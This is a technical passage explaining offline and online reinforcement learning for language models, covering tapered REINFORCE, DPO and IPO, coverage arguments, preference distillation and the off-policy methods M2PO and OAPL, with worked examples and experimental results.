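A more direct way to use failures is to give right answers a reward of +1 and wrong answers a reward of −1, then multiply each answer's log-probability by its reward. Training then makes right answers more likely and wrong answers less likely. This is ordinary policy gradient training when the model keeps generating new answers, but on a fixed dataset it can make the model unusable.

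A log-probability can't go above 0, but it can fall without limit. Raising a right answer's probability from 0.9 to 1 improves the objective by only about 0.1, while lowering a wrong answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.0001 improves it by 6.9. Lowering that probability by another factor of a thousand improves the objective by 6.9 again, even though the model had already almost stopped giving that answer. Because the same network produces every answer, these useless changes eventually damage the good answers. Sampling new answers from the model during training prevents this, because the model rarely produces an answer whose probability is already tiny.

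A negative reward reverses the inequality behind the lower bound, so training raises an upper bound instead. That upper bound can increase without limit while the true reward falls.

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, fix this by fading the push. (REINFORCE is the basic policy gradient method.) In their version, called TOPR, μ is the model as it was when it wrote the answers, and the weights are:

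right answer: 1

wrong answer: π(y)/μ(y), but never more than 1

Suppose the model gave a wrong answer a probability of 0.1 when it generated the batch. Once training has halved that probability, the push against the answer is half as strong, and at 0.001 it is a hundredth as strong. The total gain from driving the probability to zero is now finite, and Le Roux and colleagues prove that the whole objective has an upper limit. Right answers keep their full weight however unlikely they become, because the least likely ones most need reinforcement.

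To test TOPR, the researchers had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model write 16 solutions to each of GSM8K's 7,473 training questions, then trained it on those solutions in one pass. Without the taper, accuracy rose and then collapsed, and by the end most of the model's solutions no longer stated an answer in the required form. PPO made little progress because it ignores answers whose probability has already changed by more than a set amount. DPO did better but stayed well below TOPR. Training on the right answers alone was stable but substantially less accurate than TOPR. On MATH, TOPR almost doubled the starting model's accuracy.

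Accuracy was highest when right answers made up 10 to 20 per cent of the total weight, and it dropped markedly once they passed half. A developer can set this share, without changing the data, by subtracting a constant called a baseline from every reward. Suppose half the answers are right, and rewards are +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. A baseline of 0.8 changes these rewards to +0.2 and −1.8, so right answers carry 10 per cent of the weight. A baseline of −1 gives wrong answers a reward of 0, which is the same as filtered fine-tuning.

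Over several rounds of generating and training, the researchers kept only one right answer per problem and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. This method scored 79.6 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 75.4 for random selection. They named it after the opening of *Anna Karenina*, because their idea was that right answers are all alike while wrong ones differ. It helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where the model produced few right answers.

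Training with TOPR also raised a model's accuracy at checking solutions from 32.6 to 70.9 per cent. Part of that gain came from better formatting, since the share of unreadable judgements fell from 34.2 per cent to below 1 per cent. Weighting a vote among 32 solutions by the trained model's scores gave 61.5 per cent accuracy on MATH, compared with 55.5 per cent for an unweighted vote.

The taper is not always necessary. Under the default settings, which limit the size of each training step, using the plain ratio for both kinds of answer worked equally well. When Le Roux and colleagues loosened that limit and made 60 per cent of the answers wrong, TOPR still improved the model, but the plain ratio harmed it. In all these experiments the model itself had written the data at the start of the round, so they do not show whether TOPR could learn from a support desk's log. The researchers expect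 numerical difficulties with data from elsewhere.

### One batch of the model's own answers

*PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single batch of answers can improve a mathematics model that is already strong. The researchers first fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 666,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1-0528, a leading reasoning model of 2025. The fine-tuned model then answered 6,068 difficult questions eight times each. The researchers dropped questions where all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, along with very long right answers. The model then trained on the remaining 14,512 right answers and 15,703 wrong ones, without generating any more.

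Their loss avoids the runaway in a different way, by using the probability itself instead of its logarithm:

loss = −Σ R · p(y), where R is +1 or −1

A probability can't fall below 0, so the gain from making an answer less likely is limited. The probability of a whole solution would be too small to work with. If each of 30,000 tokens had a probability of 0.9, their product would be about 10 to the power of −1,373. Lu and colleagues therefore define p(y) as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 in this example.

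| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| After offline training | 90.9% | 85.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 91.4% | 87.5% |

On the 2025 competition, the model gained less than half a problem out of 30, and its answers grew from roughly 26,000 to 40,000 tokens. It came close to the model whose solutions it had first imitated, but did not beat it on either test.

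Lu and colleagues present offline training as more stable and efficient than GRPO. Separating the two stages does keep the hardware busier and lets a developer reuse one stored batch to try many settings. But they did not run GRPO from the same starting model, so the scores can't show which method would have produced the better model. They acknowledge that the best examples in the batch generally limit what offline training can achieve, and they recommend it for refining models that already perform well.

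### Learning from people's programs

PCL-Reasoner was trained on its own attempts. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (Anand, Pachika and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder case, in which people wrote all the data. It used 8,321 Python submissions to 609 problems from CodeNet, a collection of programming contest submissions with a record of what happened when each program ran. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed its tests, −0.1 if it gave wrong results, −0.5 if it crashed or ran out of time, and −1 if it didn't compile. Training compared programs for the same problem in groups of four, each with at least one success and one failure, and raised or lowered each program's log-probability accordingly.

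No model had to write or run any programs during training, and ten passes through the data took between 35 minutes and six and a half hours on a single graphics processor. The table shows the percentage of simple Python tasks in the MBPP benchmark that each model solved on its first attempt.

| Model | Before | Best | After ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0 | 48 | 2 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 13 | 54 | 0 |
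| Qwen 7B | 64 | 79 | 0 |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 56 | 57 | 57 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 3 | 34 | 11 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The largest gains call for some caution. These models had not previously been trained to follow instructions, and in the examples that Anand and colleagues print, the smallest one repeated the question and then produced stray words. Some of its rise from 0 to 48 must come from learning to answer with a program at all. The "best" column also reports the highest score from several learning rates and ten passes on this same benchmark, which inflates the result. On APPS, a harder benchmark, the smallest model gained at most 1.7 percentage points on first attempts at any level of difficulty. The main results compare each model only with its own starting point, so they don't show whether using the failed submissions helped more than only imitating the successful ones would have.

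Whether a model collapsed depended mainly on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and on the number of passes. At learning rates of 0.000002 or less, models stayed stable but hardly improved. In the useful range, about 0.00001 to 0.00005, they typically improved for a few passes and then collapsed. At 0.00002, Qwen 1.5B solved 30 per cent of the tasks after the third pass and none after the fourth.

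Anand and colleagues traced the collapse to the log-probabilities of the recorded tokens. Their variance was below 0.12 in stable runs but exceeded 3,000 in two collapsed runs. The gap between the model's preferred token and the recorded one also widened, usually faster for failed programs than for successful ones. This looks like the runaway that TOPR was designed to stop, since the training used log-probabilities with negative rewards and no taper. The researchers did not try a taper, but they suggest monitoring the variance and the gap and stopping early.

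The gap was close to zero for every model at the start of training. People had written the programs, but the models had learned from so much human code that the recorded tokens were usually the ones they would have generated. Anand and colleagues argue that human data can therefore count as almost on-policy until training moves the model away from it. In a further experiment, they took the best version of the smallest model, which scored 42 in that run, and continued training it on submissions from other people to the same problems. The gap returned to nearly zero, and the score rose to 46.

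## Why does training on a fixed set of preferences fall behind?

No program can check whether most chatbot replies are good, so developers have people or another model judge which of two replies is better. These comparisons form an offline dataset with the labels "better" and "worse" instead of a reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular way to train on this data, and it needs neither a critic nor a separate reward model.

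In controlled experiments, DPO and similar methods have usually done worse when trained on fixed replies than on fresh replies from the current model. The gap remains even when a reward model trained on the same fixed comparisons judges the fresh replies, so new human judgements can't be the whole explanation.

### Deriving DPO

DPO starts from the ideal policy under a KL penalty, π₁(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. As Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) show in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, we can solve this formula for the reward:

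r(y) = β · log(π₁(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z

Z is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it cancels if we subtract the reward of the worse reply, l, from that of the better reply, w:

r(w) − r(l) = β · log(π₁(w)/π₀(w)) − β · log(π₁(l)/π₀(l))

DPO also needs an assumption about how people choose. In the Bradley–Terry model, they prefer w to l with probability σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Equal rewards give 50 per cent, and a difference of 1 gives about 73 per cent. An ordinary reward model learns rewards that make the recorded choices likely. DPO instead computes the difference in reward from the policy's own probabilities:

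DPO loss = −log σ( β · log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β · log(π(l)/π₀(l)) )

In the router example, the reference model apologises with probability 0.8 and gives the right fix with probability 0.2, and β is 0.5. Before training, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are 0. If someone preferred the fix, the loss on that pair is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training then raises the probability of the fix to 0.65 and lowers that of the apology to 0.35, the first term becomes 0.5 × log(0.65/0.2) ≈ 0.59 and the second 0.5 × log(0.35/0.8) ≈ −0.41. Their difference is 1, and the loss falls to −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If people chose the fix 73 per cent of the time, training would settle at these probabilities, which are ideal when the fix has a reward of 1 and the apology has a reward of 0.

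Most datasets contain only one comparison of any two replies, however. If the only record is that one person chose the fix, the loss goes on falling as the policy moves further. At probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.15, and it reaches zero only when the apology has disappeared. Identity preference optimization (IPO) gives the policy a place to stop:

IPO loss = ( log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) − 1/(2β) )²

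With β = 0.5, the target for the difference is 1. The policy reaches it when the fix has a probability of about 0.40.

DPO and IPO are offline reinforcement learning in the sense that they look for the policy with the best penalised reward using only a fixed dataset. But they treat the whole reply as one action. Unlike ILQL, they don't pass value back from later states to earlier ones, so they have no explicit way of stitching. They also get no judgements of the replies the model starts to write during training.

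Hu and colleagues prove another limit of these losses. Under mild assumptions, if training improves the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor, it also moves the policy away from the ideal on prompts where the reference model is already ideal. This drawback comes from the loss, so it can't by itself explain a gap between two runs that use the same loss and differ only in their data.

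### The same loss on fixed and fresh replies

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind made such a comparison using IPO. Their four public datasets of paired replies covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. An 11-billion-parameter model stood in for human judges and relabelled every pair.

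One group of policies, with 770 million parameters each, trained directly on these pairs. For the other group, the researchers first used the same pairs to train a preference model, a reward model that compares two replies. These policies then generated new pairs throughout training, and the preference model labelled them. So neither group got any extra judgements from the large model.

The researchers plotted each policy's win rate, as judged by the large model, against its KL divergence from the starting model. They treated this divergence as a budget, since a method might otherwise look better just by moving the policy further.

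In both groups, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. This is called over-optimisation. Suppose 150-word replies in a support log solve more problems than 50-word replies. A reward model may learn that longer is better, and at first the policy improves by writing more. At 600 words customers stop reading, but the score keeps rising. Tang and colleagues found that their preference model became less accurate as the policy drifted away from the data the model had learned from. Policies trained on fixed pairs have no separate reward model to exploit, but they can keep fitting the recorded choices after doing so has stopped improving their writing.

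Training on fresh replies generally gave a higher win rate than training on fixed data at the same KL budget, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two. If anything, the comparison favoured the fixed data, because the researchers tried many training settings with it and only one with fresh replies.

The researchers then tested five possible explanations. One was that fresh sampling helps because it produces more varied replies. They saved every pair from a fresh run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them as a fixed dataset. This helped little, except on the chat dataset. Training on the same pairs in their original order reproduces the fresh run exactly, because the policy receives each batch at the point when it would have written that batch itself. Shuffling did harm only when it was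 heavy.

To test whether the fixed replies were not good enough, the researchers replaced them with pairs written by a policy that had finished training on fresh replies and had a high win rate. Policies trained on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model and stayed far below the policy that had written them.

Another possible explanation was that the preference model is better than the policies at telling good replies from bad ones. It did agree with the large model more often, on about 70 to 90 per cent of the training pairs, while policies trained on fixed pairs peaked at about 70 per cent when the researchers used their probabilities to pick the better reply. But among those policies, the more accurate ones did not write better replies. Policies trained on fresh replies picked the better reply from the fixed pairs less than half the time, but they wrote the best replies.

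To test whether comparing two replies caused the gap, the researchers trained policies only to imitate the better reply in each pair. The gap disappeared on the chat dataset but remained on the others they tested. With this simpler loss, the shuffled pairs did about as well as fresh ones, so the variety of the data seems to matter more here than its timing.

The gap narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 3 and 11 billion parameters. All of these models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the gap may be a different size in current models.

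Training on fixed data did work better when at least one reply in each pair came from the starting model. When both came from later policies, training benefited less, even if one reply was much better than the other. The policy apparently learns most from replies close to those it would write itself, which suggests that a fixed dataset becomes less useful as the policy changes.

### How often to refresh the replies

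Many schedules lie between training on a fixed dataset and generating fresh replies at every step. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) varied how often the program that generates replies received the latest version of the model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, separately on mathematics and on chat.

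In the table, Math500 is the percentage of 500 mathematics problems that the model answered correctly. AlpacaEval is the percentage of chat prompts on which a version of GPT-4 chose the model's reply over a standard one, corrected for length.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| DPO, replies sampled once | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9 | unstable |
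| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| DPO, refreshed every step | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO, refreshed every step | 58.1 | 75.2 |

The starting model wrote the fixed replies, so they matched the policy exactly at the first training step and became outdated only because the policy changed. In mathematics, refreshing them every 100 steps gave the full benefit of fresh replies, and the differences between the refreshed runs are within the margin of error.

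Training on chat needed more frequent refreshing. One pass through the 1,000 training prompts took only 32 steps, and training with a refresh every 100 steps was too unstable to use. The gap between fixed and fresh replies was also much wider, at 30 points. It was smaller with GPT-4o as the judge, but still more than 20 points.

DPO did at least as well as GRPO on most of these measures when both used fresh replies, so DPO's loss does not explain why the runs on fixed preferences did worse.

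Training with fresh replies makes a model better at whatever the reward measures, which isn't always what the developer wants. The reward model for chat favoured long replies, and the model's replies grew longer during training. Training with fresh replies on chat alone also lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0.

### Replies that nobody compared

One explanation for the gap is poor coverage of the replies that a trained policy might produce. In *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), the central example has only three possible replies, and the reference model never gives the third. The router example shows the problem if we add a third reply, a string of gibberish, that appears in no comparison:

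| Policy | Right fix | Apology | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 |
| B | 0.065 | 0.035 | 0.9 |

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the fix and the apology, which is the same for both policies. So A and B have the same loss, though B writes gibberish nine times out of ten. If we sampled replies from B, we would see the gibberish at once, and a KL penalty computed on those samples would be very large. But the penalty built into DPO affects only the replies in the dataset.

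Song and colleagues prove that DPO is guaranteed to find a good policy only if the reference model gives a reasonable probability to every reply that any policy might produce. Training on fresh replies with a reward model has a weaker requirement. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference model can't exceed 2R/β, so the reference model only needs to give a reasonable probability to replies from policies within that limit.

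A real language model gives every reply some tiny probability, so the extreme case never quite arises. But training on fixed pairs does move probability to replies outside the dataset. Tang and colleagues found that even the better replies in the fixed pairs became less likely during training, most of all in the policies trained on those pairs, so the lost probability must have gone to other replies. Song and colleagues show that this can help if the network generalises well, because the best reply may not be in the dataset. Without generalisation, DPO can just as easily favour a bad reply.

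One remedy, HyPO, trains on the fixed comparisons with DPO but adds a KL penalty computed on fresh replies, which don't need labels. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. It still did worse than PPO, which also uses a reward model to score the fresh replies.

Coverage can also improve during training. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse DPO in rounds, where each new policy writes the pairs for the next round. A slightly better policy produces good replies more often, so the next comparisons tell it more about how good replies differ from one another. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, the number of comparisons needed to get within an error ε of the ideal policy is:

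fixed pairs: C/ε²

fresh pairs in each round: the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε)

C measures how poorly the starting model covers the ideal policy, and R now limits how far apart their parameters can be. With C = 1,000, R = 7 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 100,000 comparisons for fixed pairs and 4,900 for fresh ones. Poor coverage increases the number of comparisons needed throughout training when the pairs are fixed, but mostly at the beginning when they are fresh.

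These worst-case results apply to a simplified kind of policy and assume that every round brings correct new judgements. They therefore explain why it helps to keep asking people for judgements or checking answers to mathematics problems, but not why fresh replies helped in Tang and colleagues' experiment, where the judgements came from a model trained on the old pairs.

Kim and colleagues also warn that comparing several rounds of training with a single round can mislead, because the penalty gets weaker if each round uses the latest policy as its new reference model. In the router example with β = 0.5, three perfect rounds would raise the probability of the fix from 0.20 to 0.65, then 0.93 and 0.99, although 0.65 was the ideal for that β. Part of a gain from extra rounds may come from the weaker penalty, which is a good reason to compare policies at the same KL divergence.

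### Judging may be easier than writing

A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and sampling from the policy adds none. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this by proving that training through a reward model gives the same policy as training on the comparisons directly, if the policy and the reward model can represent exactly the same set of preferences and training finds the best solution in each case.

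Swamy and colleagues still found a gap in practice. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used DPO for both methods. For the fresh version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. The reward model had the same architecture, starting point and data as the policy. Training on fresh summaries won by a roughly constant 10 to 12 points across the different numbers of human comparisons they tried.

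Their explanation is that judging a text is often simpler than writing one. In a maze, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right direction at every square. Similarly, a model writing a summary has to choose each word so that a good ending is still possible. DPO has to learn this directly from comparisons of finished summaries. A reward model only has to recognise a good summary, which it may learn from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that this simple reward model rates highly, so it can ignore many policies that fit the recorded comparisons equally well.

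Several results fit this account. On comparisons that the models had not seen, the reward model predicted people's choices better than the policies did. A reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy. Nearly tripling the number of training prompts hardly improved the fresh version, so the number of samples probably isn't what helps.

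The account also predicts that the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with summaries only two words long, and a round of training on fresh replies added about one percentage point to the win rate. When they instead rewarded overlap with a particular human summary, a round of such training added nothing. A model would need to know the human summary to judge that overlap, and if it knew the summary, it could write it out.

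The test with two-word summaries doesn't rule out coverage as the explanation, because there are far fewer possible replies to cover. The overlap test is more informative, since its summaries had their normal length. But a reward model without access to the human summaries will also score replies inaccurately. The result therefore shows that fresh replies are of little use without an accurate reward model, which could be true even if the reward model doesn't help by narrowing the search.

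Swamy and colleagues doubt that coverage explains the whole gap. They point out that HyPO does not close it, and that the gap persists in their own experiments when both versions use the same KL penalty. The second point is weaker than it looks, because DPO's penalty affects only the replies it trains on, and these differed between the two versions.

### Using the judge without fresh replies

If the judge is what matters, it should help even when the policy generates no new responses. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) tests this with a method called DP3O, which trains a separate preference model on the fixed comparisons, then uses that model's probabilities as soft labels for the same pairs.

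Plain DPO treats every recorded choice as certain. Suppose the preference model predicts that people would choose the recorded winner only 70 per cent of the time. If DP3O gives the original label a weight of 0.2 and the preference model a weight of 0.8, the new target is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76. The policy then learns less from comparisons where people are nearly evenly split and from mislabelled ones.

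The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on conversations labelled by a larger reward model, which they also used to judge the results. The win rate is an average over comparisons with the starting model's replies and with the dataset's preferred replies.

| Method | Win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 0.9 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.6 hours |
| DPO in three rounds with fresh replies | 72.7% | 2.7 hours |

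In this table, DP3O closes only half of the gap, although Zhang and colleagues call its performance comparable to the three rounds. Half is still a lot for a method that generates no new replies. The results were worse when the soft labels came from a DPO-trained policy instead of a separate preference model, so the benefit depends on the kind of model that supplies the labels as well as on the labels being soft.

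The researchers also offer a reason why the separate preference model learns better than the policy. When they trained both on labels flipped at random, the policy could memorise the flipped labels completely, while the preference model fit them no better than chance. A policy expresses its preference through the probabilities of all the tokens in a reply, which gives it many ways to fit an odd label, whereas the preference model has to reduce each reply to a single score.

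Fixed training lacks both fresh replies and a judge. HyPO adds only fresh replies and DP3O adds only a judge, and each closes part of the gap. We can't add the two gains together because the experiments used different models and tasks.

The chat experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues shows that a good reward model isn't always enough to stop training on fixed preferences from falling behind. The same ready-made reward model labelled the replies in the fixed and the fresh runs, yet the fixed run finished 30 points behind. DPO used only the reward model's choice of the best and worst replies, so soft labels might have recovered some of the difference, but Lanchantin and colleagues did not test them.

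A further experiment by Swamy and colleagues suggests that a reward model is most useful for correcting what the policy has newly begun to write. They collected new comparisons of the starting model's own summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge, and trained a reward model on them. When this reward model labelled more summaries from the starting model, training on those labels worked about as well as plain DPO on the original comparisons. Performance improved further when the reward model labelled summaries from the model that DPO had already trained.

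This also fits Tang and colleagues' shuffled data, which contained the judged replies from a whole run but presented them at the wrong time. The most likely explanation of the gap is that a policy develops new habits during training, both good and bad, and a judge that generalises better than the policy can distinguish them, but only if it scores the new replies. In mathematics, where a program checks each answer, Kim and colleagues' argument also applies, because every refresh brings new information.

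### When a fixed set is good enough

Fresh replies can make a model worse if the judge is bad. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment after flipping some of the labels:

| Labels flipped | DPO | DP3O | Three rounds with fresh replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

With 45% of the labels flipped, the win rate fell in every round of training on fresh replies, because the policy kept learning from the judge's mistakes. Training on a fixed set of preferences limits this damage, so a firm whose raters are careless or disagree may do better to train only on the recorded pairs and soften the labels.

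A larger fixed dataset can also make up for a lack of fresh replies. In *LIONs*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-2b, a model with 2 billion parameters, on up to 100,000 comparisons. On any fixed dataset, longer training soon stopped helping or made the model worse, but this happened later with more data. On a test of difficult user requests, the model scored 12.7 with 10,000 fixed comparisons, 14.9 with 100,000, and 14.6 with the first 10,000 plus 10,000 fresh ones. On a set of knowledge and reasoning tests, the larger fixed dataset did slightly better than the mixture. A developer who already has 100,000 good comparisons may therefore gain little from a single round of fresh ones.

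The case for fixed data is strongest where each new attempt is slow or expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains a research agent, a program that carries out long investigations, without any interaction during the preference stage. The agent first makes several attempts at each task. Pairing each of the two highest-scoring attempts with each of the two lowest-scoring ones gives four pairs per task, or about 21,000 in all, for DPO. Using the agent's own attempts is sensible because Tang and colleagues found that pairs close to the starting model work best.

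Developers can also get most of the benefit of fresh replies without generating them at every step. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, a refresh every 100 steps was enough, and between refreshes many machines can write replies in parallel without waiting for the model to update. If even that takes too much computation, developers can still use HyPO's unlabelled replies to detect when a policy has begun to drift from its reference model, though this requires sampling from the policy during training.

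## Can reinforcement learning use text the model did not just write?

A model's answers start to go out of date as soon as it trains on them. In mathematics, refreshing preference samples every 100 steps was enough, so slightly old answers can still be useful. It is less clear how old they can get before they stop being useful, or whether a model can learn from solutions by people and stronger models, which differ far more from its own writing.

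Reusing old text is attractive because it saves computation. Generating answers takes most of the computation in reinforcement learning for language models, according to *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026).

### Why the answers are never quite fresh

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With two right answers out of eight, the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a right answer's advantage is about 1.73 and a wrong one's about −0.58.

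The method assumes that the model in training has just written the answers. In practice, as Han and Hu noted, they often come from a slightly outdated copy, running on software that computes slightly different probabilities from the training software. The copy falls behind because large systems write answers and train the model on separate processors, so that neither group has to wait. Developers also usually take several training steps on each batch of answers, as *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) points out. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) cite measurements in which sudden increases in the mismatch between the two kinds of software contributed to the collapse of GRPO training.

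### Correcting old answers with ratios

The usual correction is an importance ratio, which is the probability the current model assigns to a token divided by the probability the older model assigned to it. Weighting old text by this ratio makes it count as if the current model had written it, just as the weights corrected for the filtering of the lever pulls.

The ratio for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small differences compound. Over 1,000 tokens, a ratio of 1.01 per token multiplies to about 21,000, and a ratio of 0.99 to about 0.00004. One answer could then outweigh all the others in the batch. The correction is still right on average, but estimating that average accurately would take impractically many answers.

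GRPO avoids the product by using each token's own ratio. This corrects for the choice of that token but not for the changed chance of reaching the text before it. GRPO also limits the effect of each ratio by clipping. Write ρ for the ratio and A for the advantage. Each token contributes

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip moves ρ to the nearest end of the range if it lies outside. With ε = 0.2, a token in a good answer stops contributing to training once its ratio passes 1.2, and a token in a bad answer stops once its ratio falls below 0.8.

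With fresh answers, every ratio starts near 1, so a token drops out only after training has changed its probability. With old answers, many tokens are outside the range from the start and never contribute. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025) found that GRPO discards more tokens as the answers get older. Many of these are tokens the model was uncertain about, which often matter most to the reasoning. In the *BAPO* (2025) experiments, older data also made the model's output lose variety faster and made training less stable.

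Clipping doesn't reliably keep the model close to its older copy either. Ritter and colleagues point out that at the first training step on a fresh batch every ratio is 1, so clipping doesn't limit that step. If the step moves a token's probability too far, clipping then removes the token from training but doesn't bring the probability back.

### Old answers are still informative

Old answers might train a model badly because they contain little useful information, or because clipping discards what is useful in them. To test this, Zheng and colleagues removed the clipping and trained a model on answers that were 256 updates old. At first the model did better than with clipping, and sometimes as well as with fresh answers, but it later collapsed. The old answers therefore did contain useful information, but a few extreme ratios eventually ruined the training.

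The M2PO method removes only the tokens responsible for extreme ratios. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* describes it as limiting the second moment of the ratios, the average of their squares, over a whole batch. Suppose that in a batch of 100 tokens, one has a ratio of 10, ten have a ratio of 1.3 and the rest have a ratio of 1. The average square is about 2.06. Removing the single extreme token lowers it to 1.07, whereas clipping at 1.2 would stop all eleven unusual tokens from contributing to the update if they came from good answers.

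Training with M2PO on answers at least 256 updates old was stable and matched the average accuracy of training on fresh answers across eight mathematics benchmarks. This is strong evidence that age alone does not make a model's own answers useless. The result doesn't extend to text from other sources, because the old answers all came from earlier versions of the same model.

Most systems still either cap the age of the answers or change the loss to tolerate old ones, as tapered off-policy REINFORCE does. The cap matters because collapse is not purely random. In one experiment in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, runs with different random seeds made almost identical progress and then all collapsed at the same batch.

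### Replacing the ratios with a regression

Another approach is to use old answers without adjusting for how they differ from new ones. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, derive a close relative of GRPO without assuming anything about who wrote the answers. They conclude that learning from old data depends on limiting how far each update moves the policy and on choosing the data well.

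OAPL, the method of Ritter and colleagues, builds the limit into the loss. It uses the KL-penalised objective, with the older copy that wrote the answers, π_old, as the reference model. For every answer y, the ideal policy satisfies

β · log( π(y) / π_old(y) ) = r(y) − V

V = β · log( average of exp(r/β) over answers from π_old )

This is the equation behind OREO, applied to a whole answer. OREO trains a critic to estimate V, while OAPL computes it directly from a group of answers. Training then minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation.

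Suppose the group has four answers, one of which is correct, and β is 0.5. The correct answer contributes e² ≈ 7.39 to the average and each wrong answer contributes 1, so the average is 10.39/4 ≈ 2.60 and V is 0.5 × log 2.60 ≈ 0.48. The advantage is 0.52 for the correct answer and −0.48 for each wrong answer. Dividing each advantage by β and exponentiating gives the factor by which that answer's probability should change, which is 2.85 for the correct answer and 0.385 for each wrong one. If the older copy was right a quarter of the time, the ideal policy is right about 71 per cent of the time.

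OAPL does not need importance ratios to correct the data. At the ideal policy the two sides are equal for every answer, so the solution doesn't depend on how often each answer appears in the data, as long as the model can fit them all. The squared error also corrects overshooting. If a large training step made the correct answer five times as likely, the next step would bring that factor back towards 2.85.

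Ritter and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics. With OAPL, the copy of the model that wrote answers received new weights only every 50 updates. With GRPO, that copy was at most one update behind, and importance ratios corrected for differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model. OAPL still scored higher on all three sets of 2025 competition problems, whether the model had one, five or ten attempts. Its output also stayed varied, while GRPO's became much more uniform. OAPL's training remained stable even with a delay of 100 updates.

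The comparison somewhat favours OAPL, because the researchers tried several values of β for it and report no similar search for GRPO. They also averaged the best score from each run, which makes both methods look better. The result is still striking because GRPO had much fresher data.

The coding experiment used even older answers, in two rounds of offline learning from the model's own programs. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight programs for each training problem, and the researchers dropped the problems it never solved. The model then trained on this fixed batch for about 400 updates. After that, it wrote a second batch for 4,000 of the problems and trained on it for four passes.

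The model trained with OAPL matched or slightly beat DeepCoder on 279 problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. DeepCoder is a public model that started from the same base and was trained with a modified GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 generated programs, while DeepCoder used about 650,000, or 580,000 if its shorter early programs count as half. The comparison is weaker because the researchers reported the best of four saved versions of their model, and because they could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6 per cent and used the lower score they measured themselves.

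### Why it helps to aim lower

OAPL's derivation uses the same β to estimate V and in the regression, but Ritter and colleagues used β = 1 for V and β = 0.001 for the regression. In the group of four, using 0.001 for both would give V ≈ 0.9986. The correct answer would then have an advantage of only 0.0014 and each wrong answer an advantage of −0.9986, so training would almost entirely consist of making wrong answers less likely. Estimating V with β = 1 instead gives V ≈ 0.36 and advantages of 0.64 and −0.36.

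*Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think* (Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues, 2026) explains why this choice matters. Subtracting the same constant from every advantage changes the policy that training aims for in OAPL's regression, but not in ordinary policy gradient training.

The example with β = 0.5 shows why. The factors of 2.85 and 0.385 average exactly 1 over the older copy's answers, so a policy can match them all. If we instead use the group's average reward as the baseline and add β to every advantage, the advantages become 1.25 for the correct answer and 0.25 for each wrong one. The factors are then 12.2 and 1.65, which average about 4.3. No policy can match these because its probabilities would add up to more than 1.

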